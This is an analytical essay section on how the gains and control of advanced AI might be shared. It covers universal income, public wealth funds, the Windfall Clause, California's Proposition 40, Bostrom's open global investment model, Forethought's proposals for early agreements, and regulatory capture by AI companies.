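
With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed the idea. With universal basic services, the government provides necessities such as food and housing for free. In both cases, citizens influence AI companies only by voting for politicians who can tax and regulate them.

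A public wealth fund owns shares on citizens' behalf. It can vote at shareholders' meetings and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Capital grants give each citizen shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them.

The main disagreement is about whether a government will keep paying people whose work it no longer needs. Industrial economies needed educated workers who lived close together, and such workers could more easily strike for political rights. If robots do the work, people can no longer threaten to strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already supports many people who can't work, especially the old. But old people vote in large numbers and have children who work, so their pensions are weak evidence that a government would support people in a country where almost nobody works.

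A public payment can shrink even when the people who receive it can vote, as happened in Alaska. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. It would have been harder to take the money away if residents had owned their own shares in the fund.

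Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for a government to spread ownership itself rather than hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. People may save too little. Widely spread ownership may protect everyone, including people who wouldn't bother to buy shares, from a few very powerful owners. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors.

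They also describe an extreme version in which citizens would have devices that could switch off particular machines, much as workers can withdraw their labour. They concede that this may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.

### Promising the profits before they exist

A company could also promise to share extreme profits before it has any. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of any profits that are very large relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

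The table applies the schedule to a world economy of $120 trillion.

| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Donation owed | Donation per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | Nothing | Nothing |
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | $0.58 |
| $3 trillion | 2.5% | $371 billion | $45 |
| $24 trillion | 20% | $8.2 trillion | $984 |

Today's most profitable companies would owe less than 1% of their profits. They might agree partly because they would be promising money they will probably never earn. In return, they might get public goodwill, find it easier to hire idealistic staff, and face less risk of a government takeover. But even a company that earned a fifth of world output would owe each person less than $1,000 a year.

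The promise might also be hard to enforce. A company earning $24 trillion a year could be powerful enough to ignore whoever was supposed to collect the donation. It could also avoid paying legally if it persuaded the other parties to change the agreement.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it removed the limit and instead gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rose enough. That stake is valuable, but the nonprofit lost its claim to nearly all the profits if they became extremely large, which is when everyone else would need the money most.

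| Mechanism | What people get | Who controls the capital | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income or services | Cash, or necessities such as food and housing | Existing owners | A later government cuts the payments |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends, public services or both | The government | Officials spend the money on something else |
| Capital grants | Their own shares | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | People sell too early or invest badly |
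| Windfall Clause | Whatever the donations pay for | The company | It earns too little, or escapes its promise |

### What companies and politicians have offered

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a list of ideas for sharing the gains from AI. According to The Decoder, the proposals include a public wealth fund that pays citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes that the fund would include citizens with no investments of their own.

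The Trump administration was considering something similar. In June, Trump spoke of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes one version that would put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children.

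The following month, newspapers reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early and links them to rising political pressure. Altman says a public stake is the best way to share the gains, but he could also want to win over Trump or secure government contracts, possibilities that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises.

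Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger share. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make the largest AI companies give half their equity to a public fund. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and initially pay out 5% a year, or $1,000 per person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says some money would also go to housing and other public needs.

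The table compares these sums for 340 million Americans, assuming each fund pays out 5% a year. OpenAI's value in the first row is a round number chosen for the example.

| Fund | Size | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, if the company is worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $7 |
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,000 |
| Enough for a $40,000 income | $272 trillion | $40,000 |

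OpenAI's stake would provide little income unless the company grew enormously. A fund that could pay $40,000 would need more than all the wealth American households own today. All three would also pay only Americans, so the girl in Azerbaijan would share the risk but get nothing.

Sanders's bill would give the government votes and board seats along with its shares, and a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. As of July 2026, the White House had published no details of its own plan.

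### Would a guaranteed income calm the rich?

A universal payment would do little for the rich people most likely to feel left out. The owner of the failed payroll company still has $100 million, which might earn her $4 million a year. Another $40,000 would raise that income by 1% and wouldn't restore her rank. The billionaire with no say over AI companies would still have none, and the 82-year-old founder would still expect to die before the licensing delay ended.

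Sharing the gains could protect the rich indirectly if it made the public less angry. Suppose a billionaire thinks there is a 20% chance that voters or a mob will eventually take everything he has. Giving up 5% of his fortune would leave him with more, on average, if it reduced that chance to less than about 16%.

But if 250 billionaires face the same danger, each would prefer the other 249 to pay. A tax would solve this by making them all contribute, so billionaires who fear seizure should prefer a moderate tax to voluntary giving.

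The historical evidence that such payments work is weak. In the 1880s, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and pensions, partly to draw workers away from socialism. Between 1884 and 1890, the socialists' share of the vote rose from about 10% to 20%. Yet Germany had no revolution until it was losing a world war in 1918, so the payments may have made workers less radical even though they kept voting for socialists. Bismarck had also banned socialist organisations, so the effect of the insurance is hard to isolate.

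Sharing AI's profits could even make the public less supportive of oversight, because a rule that reduced profits would also reduce everyone's dividend. If the dividend were $1,000, a safety test that cut AI profits by 5% for a year would cost each person $50. That is a small price for avoiding a disaster, but a company fighting the test could tell 340 million people that it was reducing their dividends.

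### California asks its billionaires for 5%

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires that a health workers' union proposed mainly to replace lost federal funding for health care. Many of the people it would have taxed made their money in technology, so their response is some evidence of how willing they are to share, even though the tax wasn't on AI.

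The California Secretary of State's voter guide entry, *Proposition 40 Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, describes the main terms. People worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026 would have owed up to 5% of their net worth, not counting real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. They could have spread the payments over five years for an extra charge. Health care would have received 90% of the money, with most of the rest going to education and food assistance.

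The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*, which is critical of the tax, adds that the rate would have applied to the whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion. The rate would have risen from zero at $1 billion to the full 5% at $1.1 billion, where the bill would have been $55 million.

The tax was small compared with recent gains. By the supporters' figures, the wealth of California's billionaires grew 144% in three years, from $843 billion in 2022 to more than $2 trillion at the end of 2025. At that rate, a $1 billion fortune would have grown to $2.44 billion, and the 5% tax would have left $2.32 billion, still more than twice the original amount.

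Opponents of the tax argued that California would lose money if billionaires left. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion. Hoover's researchers estimated about $40 billion, and calculated that lost income taxes would eventually turn this into a net loss of at least $25 billion. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions and to reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. Even a loss of $1 billion a year forever would be worth about $33 billion today at a 3% interest rate, which is less than the $40 billion Hoover's researchers expected the tax to raise. Their net loss depends on larger income tax losses that keep growing.

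In *New analysis Proposition 40 could raise billions but poses serious tradeoffs*, the California Budget & Policy Center also expected tens of billions of dollars but warned that the money would be temporary.

Some billionaires did leave the state. Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, counts seven who had publicly moved out by October, taking about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth. They include Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the investor Peter Thiel. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, stayed.

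It was less clear whether the people who left had escaped the tax. The proposal was filed only 77 days before the date that determined who owed the tax. Supporters said that was too little time to establish a legal home elsewhere, since a person has to move their daily life as well as their address. Hoover suggested that people who were certain they had escaped wouldn't have spent so much to defeat the measure.

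### How much they spent to avoid paying

By July 2026, opponents of the California wealth tax had put more than $120 million into defeating it, compared with $31 million from the union side (Stan, 2026, *Tech billionaires spend $120M against California tax*). Brin alone had given $82 million. Other opponents included Thiel, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funds a super PAC in favour of AI regulation. Larsen's example suggests that people who support AI oversight aren't necessarily willing to pay a wealth tax.

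The main committee opposing the billionaire tax had raised more than $333 million by November, nearly a third of it from Brin, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). That was more than four times what all the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races, although the committee also supported other ballot measures.

Such spending can be a good investment. Someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, so giving $100 million to the opposition would pay off if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by more than one percentage point, even if nobody else gave anything.

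52% of voters rejected the tax. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets unless voters change the law again. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that the union had offered in June to cut the rate to 2%, but Governor Gavin Newsom's office said the tax was still fundamentally flawed.

Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one, and the result was close, so the spending may have decided it. But Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the state's medical association opposed the tax for their own reasons. Some worried about how the state would divide the revenue or what would happen to its budget if rich taxpayers left. Even among voters in households earning less than $100,000, only about half supported the tax.

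Taxes on high incomes did much better. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado voters adopted higher rates for high earners, and California voters extended an existing surcharge. Opponents spent far less on the campaigns in Washington and Colorado than on Proposition 40. One likely reason is that a founder who doesn't sell his shares can have a huge fortune but little taxable income. He owes little income tax, but may have to sell shares to pay a wealth tax.

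The billionaires' resistance therefore doesn't prove that they would refuse every form of sharing. Some might accept a national tax that they couldn't avoid by moving and that their rivals also had to pay. But they had an unusually clear chance to give up a small part of very large gains, and the most active among them spent huge sums to avoid doing so.

### Paying without giving up control

Mark Zuckerberg responded differently, which suggests that control can matter more than money. According to Gioino, Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The shares lose their extra votes when he sells them. Proposition 40 could have cost him around $12 billion, and selling enough shares to pay it would have weakened his control.

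Meta's independent directors first proposed giving shareholders new non-voting shares if the tax passed and Zuckerberg had to pay it. He wanted a broader arrangement to avoid negotiating again if other places introduced similar taxes. In September he told them he would soon have to start moving out of California. They then agreed to issue one non-voting share for every existing share, whether or not the tax passed. He could immediately sell about 10% of his total stake without losing his majority, and in return he promised to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years.

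His threat to leave had little to do with escaping Proposition 40 itself, since he had lived in California on the date that determined who owed the tax. He was probably concerned about future taxes, or was using the threat to bargain. He also got more than he needed, because 10% of his stake was about twice the 5% tax. Still, once he could pay without losing control, he agreed to stay in a state that might tax him heavily.

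How wealth is taxed may therefore matter as much as the rate. InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank* (2026) reports that the Tax Foundation, a research group often critical of high taxes, warned that the treatment of voting shares could push some founders' bills well above 5%. If officials had valued Zuckerberg's stake by his votes, his bill could have been nearly five times as high as it would have been if the tax had applied only to the 13% he owns, as Gioino assumes.

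Sanders's proposal would be much harder for someone like Zuckerberg to accept, because the public fund would get votes and board seats. A fund meant only to share money could take non-voting shares instead, but then the public would have no more say over AI than before.

### What rich people tell researchers

Studies usually find that rich Americans dislike redistribution. Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area for *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*. Of these, 17% wanted the government to redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public. The wealthy respondents also tended to want less regulation of business. The sample was small and came from one area, but few wealthy people agree to such interviews.

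Technology founders seem to differ from other rich people. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies and compared them with political donors and the general public. The founders were liberal on social issues, trade and redistribution, and many supported higher taxes on people like themselves. But they were conservative about regulation, especially rules on how companies treat their workers. Few other rich people held this combination of views.

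Self-interest doesn't fully explain their views, because higher taxes would cost them money. Broockman and colleagues also surveyed university students and found similar differences between computer science and biology students, before any of them had made a fortune. This suggests that technology attracts people who already trust markets but don't mind sharing the proceeds.

Other evidence of generosity is harder to interpret. *Proud to Pay More* (2024) reports that 74% of the more than 2,300 millionaires surveyed in the G20 countries supported higher taxes on wealth. But campaigners for such taxes commissioned the survey, and someone with $1 million to invest might reasonably expect the tax to fall on richer people.

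Some founders have made larger promises. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. More than 200 very rich people have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their fortunes during their lives or in their wills. It isn't legally binding, and since most of them are still alive, it will take decades to learn how many kept it. Donors also choose where their gifts go, so the girl in Azerbaijan has no say in whether she receives one.

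The California campaign may not contradict the founders' stated support for redistribution. Most of the founders in the survey were much less rich than Brin. Some well-known technology investors also moved to the right in the several years between the survey and the campaign. And a person can sincerely support higher income taxes while opposing a wealth tax that would force him to sell part of his company.

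If Broockman and colleagues' findings still hold, founders may find it easier to share money than to accept oversight. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this pattern. The company proposed a public wealth fund and discussed giving the government a stake, while its president was one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI rules. People with these views might offer the public a generous payment in exchange for weaker oversight, and a government that accepted would share the gains without making AI any safer.

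## Could ownership or early agreements win them over?

A universal payment would hardly change a billionaire's position, so some proposals aim at powerful people directly. One would sell them shares in the companies that build advanced AI. Another would settle how to divide the gains before anyone knows who will win.

### Selling shares to everyone, including rivals

In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies develop advanced AI and sell shares to almost anyone. Buyers could include individuals in any country, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, even those of America's strategic rivals. The company might cap each country's stake at a high level, such as 20%.

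Different classes of shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000, and all three earn profits. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares for founders. This could separate money from control almost completely. If 90% of the shares were Class A, 9.9% were Class B and 0.1% were Class C, Class C owners would have 35% of the votes and Class A owners would have 31%.

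The government of the company's home country, probably the United States, would still make the rules. It could ban an unsafe product, or stop work on stronger models until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Investors might doubt this promise, because a company with huge profits and few employees makes a tempting target. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts, but an AI company creates few jobs and may be blamed for destroying many. Bostrom suggests treaties, overseas holding companies, and data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys to the American data centres. If nine countries had keys and the computers ran only while at least four countries kept sending a signal, no single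 country could stop the company, but any six could shut it down if Washington seized it.

Bostrom also expects shareholders to defend the company. Multinationals building expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors, since a minister is less likely to seize something his friends partly own. Bostrom would make elites around the world co-investors for the same reason. He admits that shares wouldn't persuade America's rivals to abandon their own AI projects today. But shares might make those projects smaller or less urgent, and might help persuade rivals to give them up if racing became obviously and extremely dangerous.

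### What Anthropic's new shareholders got

Anthropic moved closer to this model when it went public in November 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that the company will probably spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars.

The founders still have a majority of the votes. According to Lichtenberg, that majority comes from a single share with no claim on profits, so they could give away 98% of their other shares and keep their majority. A separate trust elects most of the board.

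Some powerful investors seem willing to own shares without a say in the company. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them, though both also do business with Anthropic and may care more about that. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly for only a few weeks, which is too short to tell whether owning them changes anyone's attitude to oversight.

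### Would open shareholding be less unequal?

A national project owned by every citizen might seem fairer than a company owned by people with money to invest. Bostrom disputes this using the Gini coefficient, which is higher when ownership is less equal. He imagines a project that all Americans own equally and foreigners don't own at all. When a fraction *f* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is

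1 − *f*.

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the project would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is slightly less unequal.

The second figure is a rough guess. Bostrom starts with 0.89, an estimate for all the world's wealth, and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other property. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of public shares but about 35% of wealth. The comparison also assumes that people would own AI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general, which is doubtful while founders and early backers own so much. By Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic's seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company.

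Other assumptions in Bostrom's comparison favour the national project. Ordinary Americans might not really control it, and the comparison ignores the taxes that many governments would collect from a company and its shareholders.

For elites, the more important difference is who would gain. Under the national project, a Brazilian billionaire would get nothing, and an American billionaire would get as much as an American cleaner. Both billionaires would gain much more if they could buy shares. Open shareholding might therefore appeal to people who could obstruct oversight, whether or not it reduced inequality.

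### Rewarding the people who raised the risk

The cryptographer Wei Dai objects that the model would legitimise a windfall for founders and early investors who, in his view, have made human extinction more likely. Dai says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to encourage another AI developer. When he made this objection in 2025, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Algon (2025) reviews this and other criticisms in *Open Global Investment*.

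Bostrom replied that markets seldom reward people according to their effect on extinction risk, and that society shouldn't confiscate gains people made under the existing rules. He thinks praise and blame are better responses. Governments could also tax the largest gains more heavily, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate above $1 trillion, but a rate near 100% would amount to confiscation.

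This is a reasonable defence of people who have already invested, but anyone who sees that starting a dangerous company leads to a protected fortune still has a reason to start one. As with Britain's payment to slave owners, how much people are paid to cooperate depends on their power rather than on what they deserve.

People without savings are the most obvious losers. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair, but argues that people in poor countries would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, a private company or an American government project. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who have no savings, though the poorest countries would struggle to afford many. Bostrom also warns that a public that feels left out may come to resent the company, which gives its directors a commercial reason to offer some free services.

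### Can a government protect investors and still stop the company?

In principle, a government can protect investors and still oversee AI strictly. It can promise never to take over a company and still forbid it to sell a dangerous product. Bostrom describes this as a double veto, because the company and the government would both have to approve a project, while a state-run project would need only the government's approval.

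Measures that prevent seizure could also prevent enforcement. If a company keeps half its data centres abroad so that Washington can't seize them, Washington can't easily switch them off either. Investors might also regard a long safety delay as a disguised seizure. A three-year halt could destroy most of the value of a company whose competitors kept working, and its shareholders would ask why they should be compensated for a seizure but not for a halt.

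Keys held by foreign governments would let more countries stop a system that was out of control, but those governments might also use the keys to punish American regulators for reducing their dividends. A workable agreement would need to state in advance that a safety order is not a seizure. Bostrom suggests that closer government involvement would call for extra assurances to shareholders, but he leaves the details of regulation to others.

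Foreigners might not trust American promises. Bostrom thinks property law would protect them better than a treaty. In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off. By contrast, the American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. When a critic said nobody could trust the Trump administration's guarantees, Bostrom replied that foreigners still invest heavily in American assets. That shows some trust in American finance, but a government might be much more willing to break its word over a technology that decides wars.

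### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that bargains over AI's gains, like insurance, can be made only before the outcome is known, because a party that knows it has won has no reason to insure the others.

Suppose five rivals have an equal chance of winning all of AI's gains, which are 100 units, and the losers get nothing. Each could instead take a guaranteed 20 units. The average result is the same, but a cautious person would prefer the guarantee. If the value of wealth rises with its square root, the two options are worth:

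- a certain 20 units: √20 ≈ 4.47
- a 20% chance of 100 units: 0.2 × √100 + 0.8 × √0 = 2

The guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much as the gamble of racing. That gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 4 units, since √4 = 2. Giving each of the five rivals 4 units would therefore match the value of racing and use 20 units, leaving 80 to divide.

A less cautious person, who valued the hundredth unit as much as the first, would be indifferent between the two options. Someone who cared only about being the most powerful person in the world would prefer the race, because a fifth of everything wouldn't be enough.

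Forethought applies the same idea to the United States and China. In its example, the country that gains a decisive advantage gets 10,000 units of resources and the other gets 1. Each values resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The table shows the smallest guaranteed amount each side would accept instead of racing.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader would accept | Other side would accept | Left to divide |
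|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an equal split as long as the leader's chance of winning was below about 92%. Waiting reduces what they can gain from an agreement. If the odds are even today and news makes one side a 90% favourite, the amount left to divide falls from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side the news favours. A country that is already ahead might want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share for signing now.

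Rich individuals could make similar bargains. Suppose there is an even chance that AI transforms the economy. If it does, the owner of the payroll company will have $100 million and an AI investor will have $2 billion. If it doesn't, the amounts will be reversed. If they agree now to split the total equally, each is sure to have $1.05 billion. If the value each places on wealth grows with its square root, facing the gamble alone is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed $748 million, so both gain from signing.

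This contract could be hard to make binding. If both parties placed existing assets with a trustee, it would resemble ordinary insurance. But much of the investor's fortune doesn't exist yet, and Forethought notes that courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a transfer of income from contracts nobody has signed.

### Why the winner might not pay

The commitment problem is severe for agreements between great powers, because a country that can overpower all the others may not worry about sanctions or a bad reputation. A reader of Forethought's summary of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements throughout history.

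Even an unreliable promise can be worth accepting if the alternative is a gamble. Suppose an agreement promises one of the five rivals 20 units from the winner for leaving the race, and *h* is the chance that the winner keeps the promise. The agreement is worth 4.47*h* to that rival and the race is worth 2, so it should sign if *h* is above about 45%. A rival that wasn't cautious would need to be certain of receiving the units.

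Caution has the opposite effect on someone giving up something safe. The incumbent with a secure holding of 30 and a reliable veto needed a more trustworthy promise if she was cautious. Early agreements should therefore appeal most to people who already expect AI to threaten their position, and least to those who think they can block it.

Forethought discusses several ways to enforce an agreement between great powers. The two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither got far enough ahead to cheat safely, and each could punish small violations. Cold War arms treaties worked similarly, and one limited missile defences so that both countries remained vulnerable. But a country might be able to develop a decisive technology in secret.

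Each side might also build AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement, though its rival would have to inspect those systems and be sure they worked. Or the two could jointly create an AI-controlled force to punish violations. Nobody has managed to set up such an enforcer, partly because every country would have a strong reason to capture it. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination could work, but acknowledges that political leaders may find such untested methods too strange to rely on.

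A less ambitious agreement might cover only the resources the parties expect to use in the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which made it easier to sign when nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But the parties may race to become stronger before they renegotiate.

### The danger of agreeing too soon

Agreeing early on how to share AI's gains may make the agreement fairer, but people may not yet know enough to decide wisely. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became immensely rich. People might sell their claims on AI's gains just as cheaply, and if they had lost their jobs to AI by then, they couldn't earn the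 money back.

Forethought suggests requiring people to show that they understand an agreement before signing it, and letting courts or AI judges cancel one that was clearly foolish when it was made. A simpler safeguard is to limit how much anyone can promise. If people could trade away at most 10% of their future claims, even a terrible bargain would leave them with 90%. But such limits would block some sensible agreements and give a cautious billionaire less insurance.

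An early agreement could do even more harm if it fixed the safety rules. A government could keep a promise to give elites a share of AI's profits under almost any rules. But if it also promised that no delay would exceed six months, and tests found a serious danger in the fifth month, keeping that promise could be disastrous. Forethought suggests that agreements could cover only who owns future resources, not how the owners may use them. Leaving safety rules out would follow the same principle.

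### Promises to countries outside an AI project

Some researchers at Forethought want governments, not shareholders, to develop advanced AI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that the first project to succeed might become so powerful that it effectively governed the world. Company law was not designed to control that much political power, and a private company's AI might obey its chief executive or its largest shareholders. But countries outside a government project would also have reason to fear it. They might steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. The project would therefore need to offer them large benefits and believable promises to respect their independence.

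Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out possible terms. The United States would get 52% of the shares, and the other eight founding countries would get 15% together. Another 23% would be for sale, some of it to companies and individuals, but only countries would vote. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that stopped training the most advanced models themselves and didn't attack members. Half of that would be divided equally and half according to population.

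Countries in good standing could also buy access to some of the project's AI, trade in AI products, and receive a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade.

Suppose the project earned $24 trillion a year, a fifth of today's world output, and paid it all out, and that every country outside the founding nine qualified for shares. By a rough calculation, the average outsider's government would receive about $320 per citizen. Small countries would do better because of the equal division, so Azerbaijan would get about $800 per person and India about $160. People in the founding countries would have much more, but the project could still be less unequal than a purely American one. If all 760 million of them shared the project equally, its Gini coefficient would be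 0.91, about the same as Bostrom's estimate for open shareholding.

The promise of independence would be harder to enforce than the payments. The founders could switch off the project's data centres if the United States tried to take over the project, and each would hold part of the encrypted AI model. Outsiders would have no such protection against the founders. The treaty would also end no later than five years after the project succeeded or in 2045, whichever came first. This limit would avoid fixing terms too early, but outsiders would have to renegotiate when they were probably much weaker.

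### What each remedy could fix

These judgements are inferences, since nobody has tested any of the remedies on people who expect AI to leave them out.

| Remedy | Exclusion from wealth | Exclusion from control | Exclusion from time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with few or no votes | Helps those who can afford them | Hardly helps | Doesn't help |
| Shares with substantial votes | Helps those who can afford them | Helps, unless founders keep a majority | Doesn't help |
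| Early agreements to divide the gains | Help if the winner pays | Help only if they divide power as well | Don't help |
| Guarantees to outside countries | Help governments more than individuals | Offer some protection but little influence | Help only if they include new medicines |

Wealth is the easiest benefit to share, because everyone can become richer at once. Control is harder to share, because only one owner can hold a majority of a company's votes. A vote that can't change any decision may not satisfy someone like Musk, who apparently turned down shares in OpenAI after failing to get control of it.

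Shares might even make matters worse for the 82-year-old founder, because he would then lose money as well as his life to a ten-year delay. An early agreement could help him if it exempted medical research from the delay or set a date for the delay to end. The exemption seems safer, since a fixed date might arrive before anyone had made the AI safe.

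## Does including the powerful lead to capture?

Including powerful people in a government's plans for AI may prevent a backlash, but it may also give them control over the rules. As an invented example, suppose a safety law has a 60% chance of surviving if officials draft it without the AI companies, because the companies will campaign to repeal it, and a 90% chance if the companies help draft it. Including the companies is then worthwhile only if the joint version keeps more than two-thirds (60 ÷ 90) of the protection in the version officials would draft alone. If the companies remove half of that protection, the public would be better off excluding them, despite the higher risk of repeal.

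In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By that definition, it isn't capture when a company talks officials out of an unworkable test, or when a government makes a bad policy without industry influence.

### How companies shape the rules

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. Most were academics or worked for think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

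| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would let China win |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet legislators privately or invite them to dinners |
| Funded research | 10 | A company pays for a university laboratory |
| Control of information | 9 | A developer withholds facts about how it trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Politicians adopt an executive's views to be close to him |
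| Media | 7 | A company pays for sponsored articles |

Whoever sets the agenda can shape a law before anyone drafts it. One expert said companies like to argue about technical details, where they have better figures than their critics. A debate about whether society wants a product then becomes one about how to measure its error rate, and most citizens stop taking part.

The experts disagreed about how much hiring between industry and government mattered then, but some expected it to grow once AI laws were in force. Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of technology companies, took a stake in the French AI company Mistral after leaving office. He then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

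Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that keep out competitors. They also named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve, which shows how hard capture is to diagnose. Someone who cares most about fairness may see capture in a policy that seems sensible to someone who cares most about innovation.

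The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed. The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. Some of the channels may also have weakened since. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that politicians now see AI leaders as a serious political liability, which should make associating with them less attractive.

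*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to evade or dispute existing laws. The usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency but say they did not measure how far capture has gone. News articles are a poor guide to that because they cover public events such as copyright lawsuits more often than private dinners.

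Companies' public positions may not reveal much either. Wei and colleagues write that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*, a review of the companies' lobbying, gives the same impression, though it relies on public information.

All this evidence concerns companies rather than rich people who feel left out of AI. An office landlord can lobby and host dinners, but he has no secret test results to withhold or AI jobs to offer a regulator. Consulting him about an AI law is therefore probably less risky than consulting a developer, although he might still get a rule that protects office rents.

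### Who checks the companies under the White House Accord?

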